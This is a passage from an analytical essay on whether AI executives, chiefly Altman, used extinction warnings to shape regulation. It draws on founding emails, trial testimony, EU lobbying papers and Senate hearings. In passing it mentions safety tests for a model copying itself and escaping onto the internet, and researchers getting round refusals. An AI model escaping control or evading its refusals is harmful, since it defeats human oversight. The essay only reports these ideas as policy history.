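He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents, and he wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible.

Most of this is hard to explain as self-interest. Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, so a rule about it had no obvious commercial value in 2015, and the kind of start-ups he funded would have had to obey it. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Dario Amodei. So two of the three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement were discussing this danger, and rules for it, before either ran an AI laboratory. The acknowledgements also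 weaken Hao's suspicion that Altman was writing only to impress Musk, although Musk may still have been the reader he most wanted to reach.

A sceptic's one good reply is that Altman proposed starting his own group less than three months after writing that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and that public money should go to groups that complied.

### The founding emails

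The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts responding to him. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date. The emails are not a fair sample of what the founders wrote, because they were released by two sides fighting over whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a non-profit, and some passages are still redacted.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost certainly no. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff like a start-up. The email, which Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, ends with a promise that they would "obviously" comply with and "aggressively support all regulation". Altman was writing privately,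 so he wasn't trying to impress the public, but he wanted Musk to join, and Musk had been talking about his terror of AI for about three years.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious. Altman and Musk had also been discussing a public letter on regulation. Altman advised releasing it once the laboratory was under way, with a message to the effect that, now that he was doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

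This email bears more directly on the intent claim than any other that has been published. Altman was planning when to call for rules, and he wanted to do it as the founder of an AI laboratory. He may have thought, correctly, that a warning is more persuasive from somebody who is building the technology. He may also have wanted the new laboratory to look responsible and to have a say in the rules. The email doesn't specify the constraints he had in mind, so nobody can tell from it whether they would have hurt OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI. Altman said publicly that same month that AI would probably destroy the world but that people would build "great companies" first, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

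In November he proposed a bylaw requiring OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' contracts to refer to it. This is fairly good evidence that he believed his warnings, because a founder who was using the danger only for publicity would have had little reason to put the rule in employment contracts. However, the rule would have left the decision to a board that included both Altman and Musk.

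The founders were more calculating about openness. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's president, wrote that the launch message mainly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk also wanted the public to root for them, and told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google. In December he reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. The opening paragraphs they drafted promised to benefit humanity, spread the technology widely and keep it from a powerful few. Neither man's draft mentioned extinction, their greatest fear, in this part of the pitch, which Musk expected everyone to read.

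Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that giving AI away might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever answered for the founders. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to react. If a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

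Critics quote this exchange as proof of cynicism, and they are largely right about openness. But Sutskever planned to give up openness because he feared a catastrophe. He was writing to three colleagues who didn't need a cover story, so the message is also evidence that his fear was sincere.

The founders did not conceal the whole plan. In March 2016, when a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment. Later that year Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would promote its products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. He told an aide that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million. The founders understood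 the value of OpenAI's reputation, though in this case they protected it by refusing to advertise Microsoft's products.

Much of the fear in the emails is about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be terrible because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Notes from August 2017 record that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that gave one person absolute control. In a later message to Musk, listed in Tech Emails' index of the trial documents, the sender agreed with him that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship". Fear of a rival's dictatorship is a reason to build faster, whereas fear that AGI will kill everyone, whoever builds it, is a reason to stop. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, but the emails are better evidence that the founders feared a rival's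 control than that they feared extinction.

They also leave little doubt that the founders expected AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years there should be convincing chatbots, robotics should be "completely solved", and AI should have proved a long-standing theorem. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was asking for thousands more chips, but the founders went on to plan the company around such forecasts.

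In the published emails from May 2015 to August 2017, nobody suggests frightening legislators into passing a rule that would favour OpenAI. The closest anyone comes is the planned letter on regulation.

### What the trial added

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). According to DW, he wanted Altman and Brockman removed and about $150 billion for an OpenAI non-profit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

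The OpenAI trial did not test whether Altman believed AI was dangerous. Musk's expert witness was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 statement. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe. She also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the technology's dangers, according to SecurityWeek, but Musk still raised the prospect that AI might kill everyone.

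OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman and Brockman had wanted to get rich from OpenAI despite its mission. They also attacked Altman's honesty. The Mendocino Voice names four former colleagues who testified under oath that he had lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, the former technology chief Mira Murati, and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman told Musk's lawyer Steven Molo he believed himself to be completely trustworthy. Some of the four had helped to remove Altman in 2023 and then lost the struggle that followed, and Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies. Their testimony is still hard to dismiss, because all four had worked closely with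 him and they agreed under oath.

Altman had told the senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and in cross-examination Molo put it to him that he had failed to disclose an indirect interest. Tech Brew concludes that Altman apparently did have a stake. Hao thinks the senators trusted him partly because he seemed to have nothing to gain, so his answer matters more to the intent claim than the boardroom quarrels do. If it misled the senators, they weighed his warning without knowing about one of his interests, though the warning could still have been sincere. Altman also had an interest he could not have hidden, since he ran the company.

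The testimony makes Altman's assurances about his motives less credible, but not Legg's or Amodei's. It doesn't show that Altman was lying in his 2015 emails, though it is a reason to remember how much he wanted from the man who received them.

The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" in two weeks of testimony, even on the question the court was trying.

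### How the extinction statement came about

The idea for the statement of 30 May 2023 came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, and not from the executives, according to CNN (2023). Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had feared extinction since before he began graduate study in Montreal. He had hoped the experts there would have good reasons not to worry, but he found that almost nobody was thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

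The Center for AI Safety organised the signatures. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that he kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could all sign. The statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and then to the large laboratories. More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

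Among the signatories, that description fits Hassabis better than Altman, who had already made his fears public in 2015. Hassabis had said much less.

Many of the signatories had no AI company to protect. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, 22 held posts at universities or public research institutes and 20 worked for companies that develop AI, counting David Silver of DeepMind, who was also a professor in London. The other eight included a congressman, a Taiwanese minister and Bill Gates. Company people were well represented near the top of the list, where newspapers look, but their interests differed. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which was known for an open-weight image generator and would have had reason to fear strict licensing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta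 had not signed.

Signing the statement committed the executives to little, since it contained no proposed rule, deadline or request to stop work. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the letter calling for a pause two months earlier, as O'Brien notes in a report for the Associated Press, but several of them signed this statement. Mallaby's explanation, that no laboratory wants to stop while its rivals continue, fits this choice, but so does commercial interest.

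Hendrycks answered the complaint that such warnings distract from present harms by saying that societies could manage both kinds of risk at once. He also said in his press release that it was crucial to address harms that people were already suffering. We can't judge from his good intentions whether legislators did manage both.

### What early belief can and cannot prove

The early records all but rule out one version of the intent claim, in which executives made up the danger in 2023 because regulation was coming. Writings like those of 2015 would presumably be much more common from executives who had long believed in the danger than from executives who made it up. The records are much weaker evidence against versions in which executives used a danger they already believed in.

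| Account of the executive | Weight before | Chance of finding such early writings | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up the danger in 2023 | 33.3% | 5% | 3% |
| Long believed in it, and warned governments for that reason | 33.3% | 80% | 48.5% |
| Long believed in it, and warned governments because it helped the company | 33.3% | 80% | 48.5% |

The percentages are illustrative. Each final weight is the starting weight multiplied by how likely the evidence is under that account, then scaled so that the three add up to 100. Invention ends up with almost no weight, but the two accounts in which the executive believed the warnings stay equal however many old blog posts turn up, because both predict the posts equally well.

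Altman may also have told each audience what it wanted to hear, as Hao suspects. If so, he could have warned Musk of extinction in 2015 and the Senate in 2023 without holding a settled view either time. The trial testimony makes this more plausible for Altman than for the others. It is a poor explanation for Legg, who gained so little from his early answers.

Altman's beliefs may also have changed over eight years. Shortly before the board fired him in November 2023, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. That is consistent with signing the statement in May, since a danger can be worth guarding against even if it is unlikely. But his 2015 post had called the good outcome "not the default case", so he had either become much more hopeful or begun to describe the danger differently.

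The most serious gap is that believing in a danger does not determine which policies a person asks for. Krueger and Altman signed the same one-sentence warning. Krueger later told Canadian legislators that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, while Altman wanted to keep building under supervision. Altman's preference may have come from a different estimate of the risk, more faith in his own laboratory, or an interest in protecting his company, and a person in his position might not know how much each of these had influenced him.

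### Documents that would settle the intent claim

Only records from the months around May 2023 could show why the executives chose that message then. The most useful would be:

- the notes and drafts that Altman's staff and advisers prepared for the Senate hearing;
- messages in which executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discussed whether to sign the extinction statement;
- the advice that Google's policy staff gave Hassabis before he met ministers;
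- board minutes or papers for investors that treat regulation as protection against competitors.

If an adviser wrote that talk of extinction would steer senators towards a licence OpenAI could easily get, and Altman agreed, that would come close to proving the intent claim against him. Evidence that he went ahead after advisers warned him such talk would bring expensive rules would come close to refuting the claim. Documents that record only what a company asked for would be weaker evidence.

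No document of either kind appears in the published founding emails or in press reports of the trial. The lawsuit was about a charity's promises, so neither side had much reason to look for one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not defendants, and even less of what their executives wrote to one another in 2023 is public.

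## What the companies asked governments for in 2022 and 2023

A lobbying paper shows which rules OpenAI wanted and whom it asked, though not what Altman privately hoped a warning would achieve. Of the three companies' requests, OpenAI's are the best documented. It privately asked the European Union to lighten a law that legislators were already writing, while publicly asking the United States for strict rules that nobody had yet drafted.

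### OpenAI's paper to the EU

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI it lists as "high risk", such as software for screening job applicants. The duties include transparency, traceability and human oversight. The first draft had little to do with general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the language model OpenAI sold before ChatGPT. In 2022, however, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were both considering amendments that would have covered these systems.

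In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials at the Council and the European Commission a seven-page paper on these amendments. Perrigo (2023) first published it the following June in the *Time* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after obtaining documents from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI's main concern was that all its general-purpose systems might become high-risk by default. France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, had proposed to exempt any provider that expressly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. A second clause withdrew the exemption if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that it studied misuse all the time and so might always have such a reason, while a company that never looked could keep its exemption. It suggested replacing the second clause with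 conditions that the provider periodically assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

The objection is sound, because a rule that penalises companies for what they know encourages them not to find out. The remedy also suited OpenAI very well. Its customers used GPT-3 through its own servers, so it could vet them when they signed up and cut off those who broke its rules. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, and might have struggled to meet the second condition. OpenAI's wording also didn't give any outside body the job of deciding whether a provider's measures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper for Perrigo and summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

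The Parliament was considering a different amendment, from April 2022, under which a system would be high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human writing, or misleadingly realistic audio or video of real people. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-3 and DALL-E, its image generator, could in theory do what the amendment described, whatever customers used them for. It wanted the Parliament to drop the amendment and rely on a separate part of the Act that required providers to disclose AI-generated content.

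OpenAI agreed that software for deciding whom to hire should count as high-risk. But the draft also covered "advertising vacancies", and OpenAI worried that this might include a customer's use of GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. It had a similar worry about teachers who used GPT-3 to draft exam questions. The company proposed wording to limit the employment and education categories to systems with a material effect on somebody's job or schooling.

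Under the draft, a provider had to put a high-risk system through a new assessment after any substantial modification. In the paper, OpenAI also asked for an exception for changes that made a system safer, and accepted that a provider should undo such a change if it later had reason to think the change was harmful. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessments might not apply to it, since it mostly sold general-purpose systems, but said they could slow down applications that it or its customers built.

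Besides asking for lighter rules in the paper, OpenAI supported a quick procedure for adding newly discovered dangers to the high-risk list and another for removing uses that had proved safe. It told officials, without mentioning extinction, that AGI could "profoundly benefit society" and that achieving this required oversight from outside the industry.

### What the Parliament's text gave OpenAI

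On 14 June 2023 the Parliament approved its version of the Act, which it then had to negotiate with the Council. According to Perrigo, this text met three of OpenAI's requests. It no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it did not contain the amendment on human-like text and images. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions or have no material effect on them, which Leufer thought "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo does not report that the request about safety updates succeeded.

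Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told him, "They got what they asked for." She and Leufer both work for groups that wanted a stricter Act, but the text matches the requests closely enough for readers who don't share their politics to see it.

OpenAI still faced regulation under a new category the Parliament created for "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. Their providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category, which carried fewer duties than the high-risk one.

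OpenAI's influence on the change is harder to judge. The paper went to the Commission and the Council, but it was the Parliament that dropped the amendment. Google, Microsoft and the American government had also been lobbying for similar changes. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) describes an unofficial position paper from October 2022, in which American officials warned that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. The officials may have been protecting American companies, but with so many parties asking for the same thing, the Parliament might have reached the same text without OpenAI's paper.

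OpenAI's side also had a serious argument. The American officials said that a provider may know little about what its customers do with its system. A company that sells a language model can't easily judge the risk of a hiring tool that somebody else builds with it. But the builder of that tool knows how employers will use it and very little about how OpenAI trained the model. A good rule would probably give each company the duties it can carry out. Moving most of the burden to the builder, as Google and Microsoft wanted, would often have moved it from a large company to a smaller one.

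### Meetings in Brussels and a remark in London

OpenAI's staff had first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, three months before they sent the paper. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo quotes, three employees worried that officials would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk and that more systems would fall into that category by default. An anonymous Commission official said the visitors seemed to fear overregulation, as other large technology companies do. According to the official, the employees said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

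At another meeting, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed "learning by operating", which meant releasing a model and adjusting it based on how people used it. This was an argument against heavy checks before release, although Perrigo's description of the record includes no request for a particular rule. OpenAI also said it could instruct a model to refuse questions about making dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had already found ways round such refusals.

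In May 2023, Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. He told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the AI Act, and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the remark, saying that the company had no plans to leave and would cooperate. His original statement was conditional, and a company that can't comply with a law does have to leave. But legislators were still negotiating the text, and nearly all of them would have noticed the suggestion that voters might lose ChatGPT.

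When *Time* published the paper, OpenAI replied that it wrote the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act at the time. It said that the Act had since changed substantially and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The first part of this reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks sending the paper was improper, since governments routinely consult companies.

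The reference to GPT-3 is less satisfactory. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, which it did in mid-March 2023. So OpenAI had a much more capable model by about mid-September 2022, the same month it assured European officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The statement may well have been true, and companies seldom discuss unreleased products with regulators. But the officials were writing a law that would cover later models, which OpenAI knew more about than they did.

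### What Altman asked the Senate for

Hao and Olson both describe the hearing of 16 May 2023 mainly through the impression Altman made. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), allows a closer look at what he requested. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed three:

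- a new agency that would license any effort above that level, and could take the licence away;
- safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts.

Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman said his safety tests were meant for that danger. This was the most direct connection he made in the hearing between human extinction and a rule he wanted, and the senator had brought extinction up.

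Senator Mazie Hirono remarked that nobody needed a licensing scheme to have AI-generated images labelled. Altman agreed, and said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems closer to AGI. Jon Ossoff then asked him where the law should draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He said this two months before the publication of the research paper to which Hao traces the American threshold. He preferred a definition based on dangerous abilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

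Altman's example of manipulation fits badly with his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had told Josh Hawley that the models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. A licensing requirement based on that ability might have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Altman had asked Ossoff to let him answer later in writing, so he probably hadn't thought the example through.

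Altman was more consistent about small developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not hold back start-ups, open-source models or researchers working on a smaller scale. When Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman warned against rules that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He thought the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, although small developers would still have to comply with some rules. Gary Marcus agreed, and named regulatory capture as the danger.

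A company that wanted the barrier to entry Stigler described would be unlikely to warn senators against creating it. But a start-up would still need a licence at about the point when its models could compete with OpenAI's. Altman also told Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer of them to watch.

The burden a licence would have placed on OpenAI depends on the tests. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI wanted them to build on the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4, which is exactly what Dickinson warns of. But Altman also agreed with Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. A firm that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something much milder, as IBM's witness did when she told Graham that no new agency was needed.

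Altman also accepted some rules for products already on sale. He supported labels for AI-generated content, published test results and independent audits, and he did not claim the legal immunity that protects social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. He was vaguer about OpenAI's training data. Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train on musicians' work without their consent, and he answered that creators should benefit from the technology. He told Ossoff that people should be able to keep their data out of training, then explained that he meant what they typed into ChatGPT, not what companies collected from the public web. ChatGPT already offered that choice, so the privacy rule he supported would have required little change from OpenAI, while a consent rule for music could have been very expensive.

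This pattern gives some support to Hao's claim that Altman steered senators away from copyright and privacy. But near the end of the hearing, he said it was appropriate that they had spent most of their time on current risks, and asked them to spend time on the dangers of more capable systems too.

Four senators sent Altman further questions, and he replied in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) on 22 June, two days after *Time* published the EU paper. Kennedy had asked what Congress should consider when writing a law on AI. Altman began by observing that many existing laws covered AI, including OpenAI's products, and called for "a balanced approach". At the hearing he had answered a similar question from Kennedy by proposing a new agency. The two answers are compatible if existing law is for present products and the agency is for later ones, but the written reply gives little sign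 that he had asked for licences five weeks earlier.

### Rules for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the same division more plainly in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest corporations. They gave "existential risk" as the reason to prepare in advance.

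They proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how developers deployed models. It would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They also suggested that the leading developers might merge their work into a project run by governments, or agree to limit how much AI's capabilities grew each year.

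A speed limit of that kind would have hurt OpenAI more than most companies, since it was in front and its rivals could have caught up while it waited. The suggestion is therefore modest evidence of sincerity, though the authors did not propose a figure or commit OpenAI to anything. They rejected a complete halt, arguing that it would require something like global surveillance and might still fail.

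Under the heading "What's not in scope", OpenAI's post "Governance of superintelligence" asked governments to let companies and open-source projects develop less capable models without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and warned that applying similar standards to weaker technology would draw attention away from superintelligence. The week before, Altman had told Blumenthal that independent audits of current models were very important. He may have meant voluntary audits then and compulsory ones in the post, but he didn't draw that distinction in either place.

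The comparison with the internet was odd after that hearing, because several senators had called Congress's failure to regulate social media a mistake they did not want to repeat with AI. If present AI is about as risky as social media, many of those senators would conclude that it needs new rules now.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In Europe, Google asked for much the same as OpenAI. Perrigo reports that Google wanted the Act's strictest duties to fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, rather than those that built the general-purpose system. In Washington, Google disagreed with OpenAI. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, it opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory.

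These were Google's positions, and Hassabis may not have shared them. In Mallaby's account, he asked for the summit at Bletchley. Google's comments still fit poorly with the theory that the leading companies jointly wanted licences to keep out newcomers. Google could have afforded a licence more easily than almost any other firm, yet it argued against creating the sort of agency that would issue one. It may have preferred weak rules, which Carpenter and Moss consider the more common aim.

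Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He recommended better security for the supply chain of advanced AI, from chips to finished models, a system for testing and auditing powerful new models, and more money for research on measuring what AI can do. He focused on the risk that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, a narrower danger than extinction. The tests would have applied to Anthropic as well, but it marketed itself on safety and so had less to fear from them than most companies.

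His hearing was one of six on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach (2026) examined all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and argues that they used this position to shape how senators understood AI and which kinds of rule seemed feasible. Two of the three witnesses at the first hearing came from companies, which partly supports her account. But those two disagreed about whether there should be an agency, so the senators did not hear a single industry view.

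### The requests side by side

| Date | Audience | Request | Who would bear the cost | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | European Commission, in private | OpenAI: clearer risk categories, with concern about a high-risk label for general-purpose systems | With no such label, mainly businesses that apply the systems | Absent from the passages *Time* quoted |
| September 2022 | Commission and Council, in private | OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label, no amendment on human-like content, exemptions in education and employment | Mainly businesses that apply the systems | Not mentioned |
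| Before June 2023 | EU officials | Google: strictest duties on those who put AI to high-risk uses | Those businesses | None reported |
| 31 March 2023 | Commission, in private | OpenAI: no specific rule, but stress on learning from released products | Nobody directly | None reported |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate, in public | OpenAI: licences, safety tests and audits above a threshold | Developers of the most capable future models, including OpenAI | Raised by senators |
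| 22 May 2023 | The public | OpenAI: international inspection of superintelligence projects, no licences or audits for weaker models | The same developers | Named as the reason |
| June 2023 | US Commerce Department | Google: existing regulators instead of an AI department | Businesses in each regulated field | Not the reason given |
| 25 July 2023 | US Senate, in public | Anthropic: supply-chain security, tests and audits, money for measurement | Developers of powerful models, and taxpayers | Emphasis on biological attacks |

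OpenAI sent the EU paper about two months before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and eight months before the extinction statement. Those dates make it hard to treat the paper as proof that the warnings of 2023 were a trick, although it is often quoted that way. The launch of ChatGPT took EU legislators by surprise, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. OpenAI was already asking for lighter duties when few politicians had heard of it, using ordinary arguments about cost, clarity and useful products. The paper is strong evidence that OpenAI lobbied to reduce its obligations, but weak evidence that it used talk of extinction to do so, because it asked for the changes without mentioning extinction.

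The best-known warnings probably did not help later, while the Parliament was finishing its text. Two of its committees had backed the draft a week before Altman testified, as DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports, and their version already treated foundation models separately. The post on superintelligence and the extinction statement also came after the committees' approval. The open letter calling for a pause came earlier, but its signatories wanted more control over AI, so they are unlikely to have persuaded the Parliament to ask for less.

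The two campaigns also took place under different political conditions. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign in May that Congress would write sweeping rules, while European lawmakers were already doing so. A company risks little by requesting strict regulation where legislation is unlikely, and the request earns it goodwill. Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Blumenthal said at the end that many industries claim to favour rules, "but not those rules", and that he sensed something more genuine this time. He did not know that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year which of their rules it did not want.

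### Whether the two campaigns fit together

Leufer accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation and then refusing it when they acted on the request. OpenAI has a good answer, because it asked the Senate for different rules from those it had opposed in Brussels. It had argued in Europe that GPT-3 should not count as high-risk merely because somebody could misuse it, and it argued in Washington that much more powerful models should need a licence. These views are consistent, and anyone who thought superintelligence might kill everybody could sincerely regard paperwork about job descriptions as a waste of regulators' time.

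The same consistency also helps the critics. OpenAI could ask for strict rules on future models and leniency for present products, and neither request would have burdened it in 2023. It would be free to sell ChatGPT under existing law, and would have a reputation for responsibility when legislators wrote the licensing rules. This is the most plausible version of the intent claim that the documents allow, and it doesn't require Altman to have invented the danger or to have wanted to shut out small competitors.

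OpenAI's silence in 2022 is some evidence that fear of superintelligence did not drive its policy. Brussels, unlike Washington, had a major AI law in progress and officials who wanted OpenAI's advice. OpenAI could have asked them for tests of dangerous capabilities or a threshold for the largest models, but it asked for neither, and the official who spoke to Perrigo remembered no suggestions from the first meeting. However, the officials had asked for comments on a particular draft, and a company that brought up extinction in Brussels in 2022 might have sounded ridiculous. OpenAI also supported the separate category for foundation models once the Parliament proposed it, which is closer to what Altman wanted from the Senate.

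*Governance of superintelligence* comes closest of any published document to linking the warnings with rules that suited the company. Its three authors, who ran OpenAI, cited existential risk as the reason for a strict new regime, and in the same post asked governments not to apply similar standards to systems like the ones they were selling. But they made the argument in public and gave a reason unrelated to profit, that regulators should concentrate on the greatest danger. The post doesn't establish whether that was their main reason, but it does show what OpenAI stood to gain if governments agreed.

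## Whom the attention and the rules of 2023 favoured

By the end of 2023 no government had created the licensing agency that Altman asked the Senate for. The White House had obtained voluntary promises from the leading developers and ordered them to report on very large training runs. Anyone who argues that the 2023 policy turn benefited the companies has to show that these light rules favoured them, or that talk of extinction diverted attention needed for stricter rules on present harms.

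### What legislators heard

Most lobbying happens in private, so the interviews Kevin Wei and colleagues held in early 2024 are among the better evidence of it. Wei conducted 17 interviews: two with present or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six at American civil society groups and four at European and British ones. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Wei invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways firms influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

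After agenda-setting, the experts most often chose direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13 interviews), and industry's influence over universities (10). Companies withholding information came up in nine interviews, and officials' deference to executives' status in seven. The list may have prompted some of these answers, and the experts described pressure but did not measure what it achieved.

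The companies also had means of persuasion other than fear. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of those in Washington. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry.

Leach went through the public record of the Senate subcommittee's six hearings, marking passages of about three lines and grouping them by theme. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American firms that build it are serving American values. Extinction was not among them. Even Stuart Russell, who had signed the extinction statement, told the senators that artificial general intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted a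 pause, but said he didn't think one would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush.

If fear of extinction had been motivating the subcommittee, it should have been more receptive to a pause. But Leach looked for beliefs about progress and for the industry's own view of the public interest, so her method could have missed fear. She does quote Altman on his worst fears and Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

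Her claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry is too strong. Of the 21 people in her appendix, she classes eight simply as industry. The number reaches 13 only if it includes people with past or partial industry ties, such as Gary Marcus and Helen Toner, who had become critics of OpenAI. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms.

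The news coverage that Birhane and colleagues analysed supports the same conclusion. They chose articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The British summit, at Bletchley, was largely about catastrophic risk, but the most common justifications for capture in the whole sample were innovation, red tape and the national interest.

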